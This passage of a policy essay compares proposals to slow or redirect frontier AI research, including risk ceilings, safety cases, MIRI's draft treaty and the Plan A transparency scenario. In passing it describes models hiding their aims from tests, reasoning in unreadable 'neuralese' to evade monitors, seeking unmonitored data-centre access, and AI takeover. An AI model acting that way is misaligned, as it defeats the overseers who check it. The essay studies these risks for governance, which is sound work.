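IFP doesn't think the automation of AI research justifies intervention yet, but it wants the government to prepare a plan that takes effect if research crosses a risk threshold. The threshold would apply to particular research activities, such as those that exceed a certain speed or aim at certain capabilities. Once it was crossed, the government would encourage a shift to wider use of existing AI or to safety work, which for IFP includes defending society against threats such as cyberattacks and engineered viruses.

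The rule is attractive because people who disagree about the future can still agree on it. A sceptic who thinks automated research will never reach the threshold gives up nothing by accepting the rule, while someone who expects it to get there in a year gets a plan in advance. IFP also fears what an unprepared government would do after a shock, and cites a recently proposed ban on AI data centres. IFP's version of the rule might still allow AI to improve much faster than it does now.

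The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, would write the guidelines. They would cover the thresholds, the human oversight that automated research needs, how to divide resources between capability and safety, and how companies can stay commercially viable while they move staff and chips to safety. IFP proposes giving the centre at least $84 million a year and letting it contract directly with companies, for instance to subsidise compute for their alignment teams.

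A subsidy of that kind would help a willing company, but it probably wouldn't sway one that expects the next model to decide the race. Such a company would barely respond to a small levy for the same reason. Amodei's power to block training doesn't have this weakness. IFP's plan also relies on officials noticing the threshold in time, and IFP asks how long they would have to decide if capabilities keep growing exponentially.

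### A monthly ceiling on risk

The most precise safety condition is a numerical limit on risk, which the AI Futures Project described in August as its best guess at the ideal regime. Several outside assessors, each with the same access as an employee, would estimate the chance that a company's operations cause an irreversible catastrophe over a coming period. The government would take a weighted average of these estimates, using the same weights for every company, and require each company to keep its average below a ceiling.

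The group's illustrative ceiling is roughly 1 percent a month. It starts from the stretch between the Automated Coder and top-expert-dominating AI, which beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In the example, that stretch lasts 18 months at full speed and carries a 75 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover. Regulation could cut the chance to about 40 percent while keeping the United States ahead of China. The remaining steps are arithmetic:

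1. Three frontier companies operating for 18 months make 54 company-months.
2. A 40 percent chance of takeover leaves a 60 percent chance of avoiding it.
3. If each company-month carries the same independent risk *p*, then (1 − *p*)^54 = 0.6.
4. Solving for *p* gives about 0.0094, or 0.94 percent a month for each company.

The same calculation for the unregulated case gives about 2.5 percent, so each company would have to cut its monthly risk by more than half. But the 18-month period assumes full speed, and a regime that works will make it longer. If it took 30 months, there would be 90 company-months, and the ceiling would have to fall to about 0.57 percent to keep the total risk at 40 percent. If the ceiling didn't fall, companies could take the same monthly risk for longer, and the total could exceed 40 percent.

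Risk will probably also be lower at the beginning. If each company ran a risk of 0.5 percent a month for the first 12 of the original 18 months, it could run about 1.8 percent a month for the last six and the total risk would still be 40 percent. The group therefore expects the maximum monthly risk to be higher than the average.

All of these numbers are enormous by the standards of other industries. American aviation rules allow a one in a billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight-hour. A 1 percent ceiling, spread over the hours in a month, is about 14,000 times higher, and the outcome would be much worse. The AI Futures Project makes the same point, but still thinks companies might find 1 percent extremely difficult to achieve. Companies would need plans for a training run that produces a more capable model than expected, or for a model caught seeking unmonitored access to a data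 centre. They would also need internal rules strong enough that an assessor could trust them to follow those plans under pressure.

The ceiling gives a company more ways to comply than a compute cap does. The company could slow down, monitor its agents more closely, or choose a design that is ten times less efficient but safer. It could even speed up when the evidence was good, which would leave more time later to use capable AI for safety research. This flexibility is valuable only if the risk estimates are roughly right.

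Suppose three assessors put a company's monthly risk at 0.2, 0.5 and 3 percent. With equal weights, the average is 1.2 percent, and the company must stop. If the most worried assessor gets a fifth of the weight and the other two get two fifths each, the average is 0.88 percent, and the company may continue even though nothing about it has changed. When the group made the proposal, it noted that METR's existing risk report contained no numerical risk estimates.

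### Whether anyone can judge the evidence

By late November the AI Futures Project had published an argument against relying on such judgements yet. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, considers a regime in which a company must convince outside auditors that a model is safe before deploying it, and must halt development if they remain unconvinced. Westover thinks nobody currently knows how to make a compelling case, even in theory, that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would have to fall back on unprincipled judgements while companies and investors pressed them to let progress continue. Companies would probably carry on as before "with a stamp of approval".

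A good safety case would need very strong evidence. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a model is hiding aims of its own. To bring that down to 1 percent, the company needs evidence that is about 25 times as likely to appear if the model is honest as if it isn't. Good behaviour in tests falls well short, because a model that was hiding its aims would also try to behave well in tests. Researchers might find stronger evidence by examining the model's internal workings, but people writing a rule that takes effect next year can't assume that they will.

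Lifland, who belongs to the same group, agrees that contested judgements are unavoidable given the current state of risk assessment. He still supports giving the government the power to block models, because the alternative is to trust companies to weigh risks to the public against benefits to themselves. That seems a good reason to have the power, but it doesn't follow that the government would use it often enough to control the pace of AI progress.

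Westover's other main objection is that such a rule takes effect too late. Even a company that knows where the danger begins shouldn't plan to stop just short of it, because stopping may be harder than expected. Someone could also steal a dangerous model, or the recipe for one, before the company deploys it. This objection is strongest against a rule that requires assessment only before deployment. Amodei's proposal partly answers it by assessing models from the start of training and including security in the assessment. But a thief could take research methods that no assessment of a particular model would cover.

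Rivals have reason to doubt a company that promises to stop once things become dangerous, and by the time it does stop there may be no time left to negotiate with anyone else. A delay now that sets the company back is more convincing. Companies might also avoid tests in which a model could misbehave, such as cybersecurity evaluations, because bad results could halt their work. Mandatory outside testing, which Amodei proposes, would make this harder to do.

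To limit the pressure on assessors, Amodei would have the government do the testing or license the organisations that do. He would also keep companies liable for harm when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with AI legislation. Mowshowitz quotes and endorses this liability proposal. It would give a company a reason to care whether its safety case is true as well as whether an auditor accepts it. Liability can't provide that incentive for the worst outcomes, because no company could pay for the damage and, after a takeover, there might be no court to order payment.

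The AI Futures Project had already acknowledged another weakness in August. A monthly ceiling on risk favors work that lowers risk soon, and much alignment research may take years to produce useful results. If a company's risk is 1.2 percent, a better monitor that lowers it to 0.9 percent lets the company continue, while a study of how models acquire their aims does not. A company that plans ahead would still fund the study if it expected to face the ceiling again with a more capable model, but it might also wait for a rival to publish the answer. A separate minimum for safety research would address this more directly, but officials would again have to choose a number.

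Westover would still develop risk assessment, but with simpler limits already in force, such as a cap on research compute or a six-month wait before companies can use new models for AI research. He fears that safety cases would block nothing, but also that they could halt progress for too long and let an adversary get ahead. Both fears follow from not knowing what evidence is good enough. A strict assessor who sees no convincing case must stop the company indefinitely, and Amodei calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Lifland believes that making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. He would therefore pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to seek an international agreement.

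## International agreements that stop capability research or make it public

Two groups have worked out in detail how a deal between the United States and China could govern AI research. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, considers superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) a threat to human survival. Its deal would ban the research that leads towards superintelligence. The AI Futures Project's deal would let that research continue slowly and require companies to publish nearly all of it.

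### MIRI's draft agreement

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, wrote a draft treaty with a commentary on each article. They think nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, and that even a 10 percent chance of extinction is far more than governments accept from any other technology. The United States and China would lead a coalition of as many countries as possible, and each would have a veto over its decisions. The coalition would limit how much compute anyone may use to train a model:

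| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| More than 10^24 operations | Banned |
| 10^22 to 10^24 operations | Needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site, and may use only methods on an approved list |
| Fewer than 10^22 operations | Unrestricted |
| Further training of a model older than the agreement | Banned above 10^23 operations |

The general ban starts slightly below the amount of computation developers used for models near the frontier in August 2025. People could keep using existing models. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24, so a small unmonitored cluster would be little use for a banned run.

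These limits would soon stop working if researchers kept finding better training methods. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold a year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations to train today would take only 10^22 in a little over four years, and anyone could then train it without permission. The coalition could keep lowering its thresholds, but it would eventually have to monitor home computers, which may be impossible and which Scher and colleagues think would be wrong. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer cut the compute needed about sevenfold, as much as around two years of ordinary progress would. An approach unlike today's neural networks might need far less compute from the start.

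The coalition would therefore also restrict research into training methods that make general-purpose models significantly more capable or much cheaper to train, ways to spread training across unmonitored sites, advances in making AI chips, and more efficient chip designs. A coalition body would ban some of this research and have governments monitor the rest. Nobody could fund, teach, publish or host the banned research. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea", but they think a halt can't work without it.

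Research on particular applications would stay legal, including medical diagnosis, drug discovery, climate modelling and robots for specific tasks. The coalition could also exempt some work from the training limits, such as self-driving cars and safety evaluations. Alignment research isn't on the restricted list, so it could continue on existing models, but the coalition would have to decide how to classify alignment work that also makes models more capable. A researcher who misjudges such work could be punished for doing banned research under MIRI's draft, whereas a company that misjudges it under a capability cap uses up some of its allowance.

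Governments would also monitor researchers who work close to the restricted areas. American and Chinese officials could interview them, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development, so the number of people to watch most closely is manageable. They also cite an international centre that kept Soviet nuclear scientists employed on peaceful work after the Cold War. A similar centre could pay former capability researchers to work on alignment, but the draft's articles on research don't require one. Like a cap without a safety floor, the ban would stop capability research without itself funding safety research.

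The halt could last for decades. Conditions for ending it might include years of success in alignment research, a consensus that the methods work on superintelligence, and a globally monitored project to develop AI cautiously. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the world would forgo useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, and governments would gain powers they could abuse. They consider the current path worse for freedom, because a handful of people at a private company could end up controlling a superintelligence.

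The draft doesn't restrict the use of existing models because, in August 2025, they didn't seem capable of advancing AI research much. A year later, Claude models led about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development. An agreement signed now would therefore need to control how people use existing models as well as how they train new ones. Scher and colleagues had warned that waiting would make such controls necessary, and that they would be more invasive.

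### Plan A

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026. It is a year-by-year scenario in which the US government follows the group's advice, and what the group calls a "verified slowdown", according to Axios' *First look*, delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains the main steps in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*:

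1. The United States and China take joint control of the supply of new AI chips and track down the existing ones. They put the chips in data centres that both countries can audit. The group estimates that they could find 98.5 percent of existing chips.
2. Companies keep training better models, up to a ceiling on capability that both governments raise at the same time.
3. In the mid-2030s they pause at about the level of top-expert-dominating AI. They confine these AIs to secure data centres and put them to work on alignment.
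4. Once people are very confident that the AIs are aligned, perhaps around 2040, development continues to superintelligence.

If nobody has solved alignment by then, the pause can go on indefinitely. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, told the 80,000 Hours podcast (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026) that the plan rests on four principles: buying time, making research transparent, spreading AI widely and keeping progress reversible. Reversibility is included because chips pile up during a slowdown. If the deal collapsed, companies would resume the race with perhaps 10 or 100 times as much compute, so he wants countries to destroy the data centres built since the deal began.

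The group calls its version of openness "total research transparency". Companies would do research in one set of data centres and serve customers in another, where most conversations would stay private. In the research centres, anyone could read the code, the experimental results and the AIs' written reasoning, and could buy compute to run experiments on the latest models. The models' weights and some of the training data would stay secret. To make the weights hard to steal, the group would limit all outgoing data to about one megabyte a second and copy all of it to a public database. At that speed, sending out 10 terabytes of weights would take about four months, even using the whole connection.

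### How publication is meant to move effort towards safety

The August 2026 proposal for a safety minimum also relied on publication, but only for safety work. Plan A extends publication to capability research, mainly to help governments and companies make better decisions and to make power harder to abuse. Publication should also make capability research less profitable.

Suppose a company can discover a better training method at a cost of 10. If it keeps the method secret for a year, its lead over rivals brings in 30. If rivals can copy the method the same day, the company gains perhaps 4 from growth in the whole market. The company therefore has a good reason to do the research only if it can keep the method secret.

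The group applies this to the way models reason. Today's models do much of their reasoning in text that people can read, which helps developers notice when a model is planning something bad. A model might become more capable if it reasoned in strings of numbers that nobody can read, a format researchers call neuralese. Each company has a reason to work on neuralese in case a rival develops it first. If all research were public, each company could see that its rivals weren't working on it. A company that pursued it anyway would make its own models harder to monitor, and its rivals would immediately share the advantage.

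This incentive is weaker for advances that are hard to copy from a published description, such as huge collections of training tasks or software designed around particular chips, so companies would still compete over those. Publication also doesn't make safety research more profitable. A company that gives up on a capability project might use the chips to serve customers instead. In Plan A, much of the pressure to do safety work would have to come from regulators who require a convincing safety case before allowing more capable models.

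Publication would help more directly by letting more people do the safety research. Only a small fraction of the people able to do alignment research can study the latest models from the inside. A METR researcher writes on the blog Planned Obsolescence that when METR, as an outside group, prepared a report on the risks at several AI companies, it had to decide in advance which questions were relevant and justify each one. It could not make open-ended requests, such as asking a company to describe its training process in detail. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and for months only a small team at METR could discuss them. When the team could finally talk to other experts, those experts raised many considerations it had missed.

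Companies could also check whether their rivals keep promises to accept a safety tax. Kokotajlo compares this tax to the cost of seat belts, and thinks nobody can build an aligned superintelligence at maximum speed. A company might agree to use a slower design whose reasoning people can read, but only if its rivals do the same. If the training code were public, rivals' engineers could check this themselves. The METR researcher adds that the rules wouldn't need to anticipate every trick, because informed outsiders could object as soon as a company violated the spirit of a rule.

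Openness could also discourage some safety research. The AI Futures Project worries about "safety theater", in which companies avoid tests that might make them look bad because they can't hide the results. I expect outsiders would run some of these tests instead, since the plan lets them.

### Four levels of openness

The AI Futures Project compared total research transparency with three alternatives and made what it calls very rough guesses at how much new algorithmic knowledge would leak to covert projects under each.

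| Level | Who can see the research | New training runs | Share that leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Everyone, apart from weights and some data | Yes | about 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Researchers on site and auditors from both countries, who release redacted reports | Yes | about 47% |
| Algorithmic security | Researchers and auditors who may not leave the site or send information out | Yes | about 14% |
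| Shutdown | Nobody, because large-scale research stops | No | none to leak |

Total transparency leaks less than 100 percent of progress because some progress consists of large datasets that stay secret. Filtered transparency still leaks nearly half, mostly because researchers go home at night knowing the ideas. Only algorithmic security stops that, but it has a major drawback, which is that outsiders would have to trust a few confined auditors to judge whether the research was safe.

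The group prefers total transparency because it worries more about bad regulation than about covert projects. Under the other two levels that allow research, a few officials would have to judge safety cases with advice from a small circle of experts, many of them employed by the companies under review. If the evidence were public, anyone could point out a mistake.

The METR researcher notes that this would make companies lose extremely valuable intellectual property and the United States give up much of its lead over China. Even so, Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* quotes Boaz Barak of OpenAI as saying that he loves the push for transparency, though he doesn't agree with everything in the plan.

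### Whether publication helps covert projects

MIRI's draft treats the spread of better training methods as a threat to the whole agreement, while Plan A would put most of those methods online. A covert project with the 1.5 percent of chips that inspectors failed to find would need methods about 67 times as efficient to train what all the world's chips could train when the deal began. If it made no discoveries of its own, it would depend on whatever leaked. The table applies the group's leakage guesses to two rates of progress.

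| Level of openness | Years if efficiency improves threefold a year | Years if research goes at half that pace |
|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | 6 | 11 |
| Filtered transparency | 8 | 16 |
| Algorithmic security | 27 | 55 |

Publication clearly helps the covert project. But total transparency with research at half pace gives the world more time than filtered transparency at full pace, so the time gained depends heavily on whether Plan A really slows the research. The group also relies on slower research as its main defence against leaks, because it leaves fewer new methods to leak. In the group's own, more detailed model, a covert project would need more than a decade to start an intelligence explosion, according to Astral Codex Ten.

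Slowing the research may be the hardest part to enforce. The group would let companies trade permits for some activities, but acknowledges in the discussion of *Our Response to Seb Krier on Plan A* that limits on algorithmic progress are harder to set up as tradable permits. A single published discovery as large as the transformer would also cut the 11 years to about 6. A defender of the group's model replies, in the LessWrong discussion of *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, that sudden leaps have rarely come from methods that use far less compute than the frontier. That is a fair reason to think a leap is unlikely in any given year, but the deal has to last a decade or more.

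Publication also conflicts with the plan's principle of reversibility, because countries can't make a published algorithm secret again if the deal collapses, though they can destroy the new data centres.

### Whether research should continue at all

The AI Futures Project is sympathetic to a shutdown, which it calls Plan S, but thinks it would be unstable. Alexander points out that the last nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia fell apart over Ukraine and expired in 2026, and that the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. If a halt collapsed after 20 years with alignment still unsolved, the race would resume, possibly with better chips. He therefore wants to get what the world needs from the deal within a decade or two.

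A halt might also give cheaters a better chance of taking the lead. Kokotajlo argues that under Plan A, a covert project couldn't keep up with the open ones. During a shutdown, there would be no open projects to stay ahead of it. This is a good argument for Plan A if the main danger is that one country uses AI to dominate the others. It is weaker if the danger is the AI itself, because a misaligned superintelligence could be catastrophic even if the project that built it was in second place. Scher and colleagues worry mostly about the AI itself, so they want to keep everyone below the dangerous level of capability.

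The deepest disagreement is about who can solve alignment. Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers could do it in a decade, but finds it plausible that a billion aligned AI researchers thinking 100 times as fast as people could do it in a few years. Scher and colleagues reply that AIs weak enough to be safe may be unable to solve the problem quickly, while stronger ones may be neither aligned nor controllable. They want to stop before AI can automate AI research, whereas Plan A pauses well after that point to use the AIs. MIRI therefore needs an agreement that lasts however long human researchers take to solve alignment, while the AI Futures Project needs honest work from AIs it can't yet fully trust.

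The two camps partly agree. Nate Soares of MIRI, whom Mowshowitz quotes, calls Plan A the best concrete vision of a positive future he has seen. He doubts it would work as written, because he expects people and AIs working together on alignment to settle on wrong answers. But he thinks the attempt might produce evidence that persuades world leaders to shut the research down.

Both plans need a way to settle disputes over particular methods. Under MIRI's draft, either leading country can veto a change, so a deadlock generally leaves banned research banned. A critic argues in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* that Plan A explains in detail how both countries would see what was going on but has no procedure for deciding what to allow. If the countries can't agree that a new method is dangerous, it isn't clear what would stop a company from using it.

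Neither group expects its plan to be adopted soon. Scher and colleagues say the political will doesn't exist, and propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. In July 2026 Plan A gave itself or something similar a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that even if it does happen, the chance of total catastrophe would be about 15 percent. By early August he had revised his estimate of the plan's chances, and he told Lawfare that the open letter from AI company employees was "really encouraging". He may also regret that little of importance happens in the scenario until the deal with China, because he now thinks the United States is more likely to get that deal if it first regulates its own companies.

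## The case against requiring redirection

The Trump administration has largely resisted binding rules for American AI companies. It worries that slowing the companies down would let China pull ahead, and its adviser David Sacks says the rules would benefit the companies asking for them. Other opponents argue that delay would mean more deaths and less wealth, or that safety researchers need stronger models to make progress.

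### The fear of being overtaken

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. He added that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead on AI.

In a Washington Post column, *The AI danger that matters most?*, Thiessen (2026) argues that falling behind in AI is far more dangerous than falling behind in the nuclear arms race. If the Soviet Union had pulled ahead in missiles, the United States could have built more of them. But better AI helps to build better AI, so a country that loses the lead may never recover it, according to Chris Brose, president of the defence company Anduril.

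The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner adds a safety argument in *The free world must prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness*. He expects superintelligence to give a decisive military advantage, and fears that two countries in a close race would abandon caution. A country with a comfortable lead could slow down at the most dangerous stage. Someone who accepts this argument could oppose redirection today and still want it later.

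Fear of a catastrophe may not restrain either country. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) models a race in which a disaster would hurt both sides equally, whoever caused it. Suppose the first country to build superintelligence has an 80 percent chance of winning a prize worth 10 and a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster that means a loss of 100 for each country. Building first is worth 8 − 20 = −12. Letting the rival build first is worth −20. If the loss is 200, the values are −32 and −40, so building first is still better by 8.

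In the earlier example of companies A and B, larger losses did lead A to shift to safety, because A's restraint reduced the danger even if B carried on. Tan's result depends on the rival going ahead anyway and being just as likely to cause the disaster. One of Tan's remedies is to share the prize. If the winner had to give the other country half, neither would gain by going first.

In *Against racing to AGI*, the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reject the assumption that the rival is certain to race. They think one country's racing makes the other more likely to race, and that cooperation or deterrence could dissuade it. They also doubt that a small lead would let anyone dominate the world. But they concede that racing may be justified against a rival that is certain to race, so the case against requiring redirection depends mostly on Bessent's claim about what China would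 do.

A moderate American limit that the government could quickly lift would test that claim better than more speeches. Diplomacy might also help. Before the November summit in Shenzhen, Bessent announced a dialogue with China on superintelligence, covering how to test models before release and how to warn each other of serious incidents. But *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump had said in September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

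### How large the American lead is

In August the AI Futures Project estimated the American lead over China at about 4 to 8 months. In November Dan Wang put it at 6 to 9 months in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. A commenter in *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform* (Abu Baker, 2026) notes that the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on 23 October, scores 162 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a level that an American model first exceeded six months earlier, on 23 April. That comparison leaves out the stronger models that American companies haven't released.

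The AI Futures Project estimates that if the United States halted completely, China would need about a year to catch up. That is longer than the six-month gap between them because American companies have kept producing models and methods for Chinese companies to copy, and a halt would end that.

Parrack's *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026), written for the research group Forethought, argues that America's real advantage is in compute, where it leads China by about nine to one. Other estimates are similar. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) gave the United States 77 percent of total capacity and China 12 percent, a ratio of a little over six to one. Wang puts the ratio at seven to one, and Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts it at ten to one.

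Parrack estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart. Research doesn't speed up in proportion to compute, so the American lab might do research about 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally capable. The United States could then match China's research speed with a fraction of its own compute, or use twice as much compute as China for research and still extend its lead, with the rest going to safety, security and other uses.

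The table applies these figures to different caps. It assumes that the Chinese lab keeps 66 percent of its compute on capability research, the share in Dean and Larsen's example company, and needs a year of its own research to reach today's American level. It also assumes that no lab copies another's work. The last column assumes that Beijing pools several companies' chips and gives the lab three times its present compute.

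| American share for capability research | American speed (Chinese lab today = 1) | Time for China to catch up | Time if China pools its chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66% (no cap) | 1.9 | never | never |
| 20% | 1.03 | never | 17 months |
| 15% | 0.89 | 9 years | 14 months |
| 5% | 0.51 | 2 years | 10 months |
| 0% (halt) | 0 | 1 year | 7 months |

Parrack's argument works well for a moderate cap as long as China's chips stay divided among its companies. The paper considers three objections, and the first, that China could pool its chips, is serious. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that national totals matter less than whether China can concentrate enough chips in one lab. CSIS thought China could match the leading American training runs when they used about 100,000 chips, but it expected a single frontier model to need millions by 2030, which would be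 much harder to match.

The AI Futures Project would let American companies speed up again if China were about to dominate. The government would have 14 months or less to react, so it would need to notice the pooling early and have a rule for lifting the cap.

Parrack's second objection is that export controls on chips might fail. In one of Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028, the United States leaves loopholes in the controls and Chinese companies use them to catch up. Parrack's third objection is that the United States might misjudge its lead and lose it by accident. A good count of the chips that China's strongest lab uses for research would help assess all three objections, and would be more informative than another comparison of released models.

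Compute is also useful for running AI. Parrack points out that if both countries had equally good models, the United States could run about nine times as many AI workers, including for defence. A cap would leave more chips for this. Brose's argument suggests in reply that nine weaker agents may be no match for one that is much more capable, though nobody knows how many weaker agents it would take to match a stronger one.

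### How copying and theft change the estimates

tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, divide Chinese progress into what China produces itself and what it gets from the United States, for example through smuggled chips, espionage or distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. They want to know how large the gap would be if American companies slowed down.

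Distillation helps a follower approach the leader, but it isn't enough by itself to overtake the leader. Under a 20 percent cap, the Chinese lab in the first case could nearly match the leader by copying it and still fail to overtake it, because the Chinese lab's own research is slightly slower. If China pooled its chips, copying would make things worse for the United States, since the pooled lab could close the gap quickly and then pull ahead through its own research.

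Slower American progress would also leave developers elsewhere with less to copy, and the essay *America First* predicts that this would slow their open models too. The size of the effect is uncertain. If American companies cut off distillation for a few months and their lead over China grew sharply, that would be good evidence that China depends on distillation.

Theft is more abrupt, because a spy who steals a model's weights can erase a lead of any size overnight. To use invented percentages, suppose a company with a 12-month lead has a 60 percent chance of losing it to theft, so its expected lead is 4.8 months. If it spends four of those months on security and cuts the chance to 20 percent, its expected lead rises to 6.4 months. This is why Parrack and the AI Futures Project think slowing down could leave the United States further ahead.

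Harjas (2026), in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*, goes further and says it makes no sense to push the frontier until the labs can keep out a hostile state. In July a cybersecurity startup broke into OpenAI by taking over two employee accounts. The breach is alarming, but it supports a security requirement more directly than a cap, because a company could sell customers all the compute freed by a cap and leave its models just as easy to steal.

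### The benefits lost by delay

Better AI could speed up economic growth, cure diseases and slow ageing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, say one of the main arguments for it is that, if aligned AI would bring these benefits, people should prefer to have them sooner.

About 60 million people die each year. If better AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, a year's delay would mean 6 million more deaths. The world economy produces more than $100 trillion a year, so if better AI would raise output by 5 percent, the same delay would cost over $5 trillion. These figures don't include the services today's customers would lose, which Gan has modelled.

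Extinction, however, would kill about 8 billion people. If we count only people alive now, a year's delay that causes 6 million deaths is justified if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 0.075 percentage points. Someone who puts the total risk at 1 percent, and thinks a year of extra safety work would remove a twentieth of it, would expect a reduction of 0.05 points and should oppose the delay. In the AI Futures Project's illustrative figures, regulation cuts the chance of an AI takeover from 75 percent to 40 percent, which would justify a far longer delay.

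So the argument from lost benefits is sound if the risk is small, but weak if the risk is anywhere near what many AI researchers fear. Sacks thinks people exaggerate it. "I think this is becoming a panic," he says in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. Counting future generations would make extinction worse, while the prospect of very long lives would make delay worse for people who die before such lives become possible.

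Redirection would also delay only some of the benefits. Under a cap, hospitals and companies could keep using existing models, possibly at lower prices. New drugs would still have to go through trials, however quickly AI designed them. Economists could estimate the loss by comparing the gains when a hospital or factory upgrades to a new model with the gains when it first adopts an old one.

Parrack doubts that full speed is even the fastest way to get there. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release delayed OpenAI by weeks to months in 2026, and the company has notified more than 100 organisations about misbehaving agents. A steadier pace might avoid some of these setbacks. But a cap that cuts capability compute by three quarters would probably cause much more delay than it prevented.

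### Whether safety research needs stronger models

If alignment research advances mainly when researchers get better models, slowing capability research slows alignment research too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give two reasons to think that it does advance this way. The first is that findings about weak models may not hold for strong ones, which is also why Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense. The second is that strong models can do alignment research themselves, and OpenAI planned to build an automated alignment researcher for this purpose.

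They reply that slower progress gives researchers longer with each generation of models. Suppose safety researchers produce 1 useful result a month with the first model, 2 with the second and 4 with the third. If a new model arrives every six months, the researchers have 42 results when the fourth arrives, after a year and a half. If a new model arrives only once a year, they have 24 results after a year and a half, but 84 when the fourth model arrives, after three years.

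Opponents are right that with a slowdown, researchers would know less about safety on any given date. But they would know more by the time AI reaches a given level of capability, and the danger of losing control depends mostly on capability. The date matters more for dangers that already exist, such as criminals using today's models, or if a rival reaches the dangerous level as soon as it would have without the slowdown.

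The reply also assumes that time spent with weaker models is useful. If the important problems appear only in the third model, the extra months with the first two are wasted. That would be a reason to hurry to the third model and slow down there, much like saving the lead for later. Companies could check this now by testing safety methods developed on one generation of models, unchanged, on the next two. If most still work, early research time is valuable.

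Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that much safety research is useful only if a developer can hold back from building more capable models. Tests for dangerous abilities or hidden aims can show that a company's next model will be more capable than the company can manage safely, but a company that can't stop gains little from knowing this. Laws and public debate also take time, and better models don't speed them up much.

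This third argument also objects to slowing capability research, but a safety floor need not slow it if the compute is diverted from serving customers. Safety researchers would then get the newest models on the usual schedule and have more chips to use with them. Spillover from safety research might even bring the next model sooner.

### Regulatory capture and government power

Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, accuses Amodei of seeking "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect the companies they are supposed to restrain. In response to Amodei's November plan, Sacks wrote that audits and assessments are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", and that the plan would not work for the many small custom models businesses now use (quoted in VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*).

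In September, Trump's former AI czar told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down by themselves if they were worried. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he rejected an exemption from antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", as well as any approval process that would replace product liability. He also questioned the independence of METR, the evaluator Amodei had suggested. He wrote that if the companies insisted on their own framework, it would be "just another bid for regulatory capture" (quoted in *Against AI Regulatory Capture*, The Patriot Post, 2026).

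His point about fixed costs is a good objection to approval rules that cover everyone. It has less force against SB 27, which covers only the largest developers. But exemptions leave a gap, since safety advocates also worry about small models that anyone can download and modify.

A percentage cap could protect the leaders even if it added no paperwork. Suppose a leader has 100 units of compute and uses 70 for capability research, while a challenger with hardly any customers has 20 units and uses 18. The challenger does about a quarter as much capability research as the leader. A 15 percent cap would leave the leader 15 units and the challenger 3, a fifth as much, and the challenger would have to find customers for its other chips or leave them idle. A cap that applied only above some absolute amount of research compute would avoid this.

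Not everyone who distrusts the companies reaches Sacks's conclusion. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slowdown. But he takes this as a reason not to let the industry police itself, and thinks an unrestrained race is likely to lead to the worst outcomes. Alex Bores, a New York assembly member quoted by Axios, points to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits. Those efforts are odd if OpenAI wants audits as a barrier to smaller rivals, though it might prefer rules it had helped to write.

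If the largest companies supported SB 27, which would restrict them and spare startups, that would reveal something about their motives. But a company's motives don't determine whether a rule is good. A government could check the effect on competition more directly by counting how many new companies train large models before and after the rule.

The worry about government power is strongest when officials have discretion, as they would under Amodei's proposal to let the government block training runs. A fixed percentage leaves less room for abuse, though SB 27's quarterly reviews would restore some of that discretion.

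Sacks's alternative leaves each company facing the prisoner's dilemma unless the companies can agree among themselves. He says they are pretending that antitrust law prevents this. The Justice Department could settle the question by stating whether it would challenge a specific agreement to slow down. His preference for liability will be tested in the European Union, which from 9 December 2026 will treat standalone software as a product under strict liability, so an injured person won't have to prove that the maker was careless. If AI companies respond by moving more of their research to safety, the case for a cap or a floor will be weaker.

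## Whether safety work can be separated from capability work

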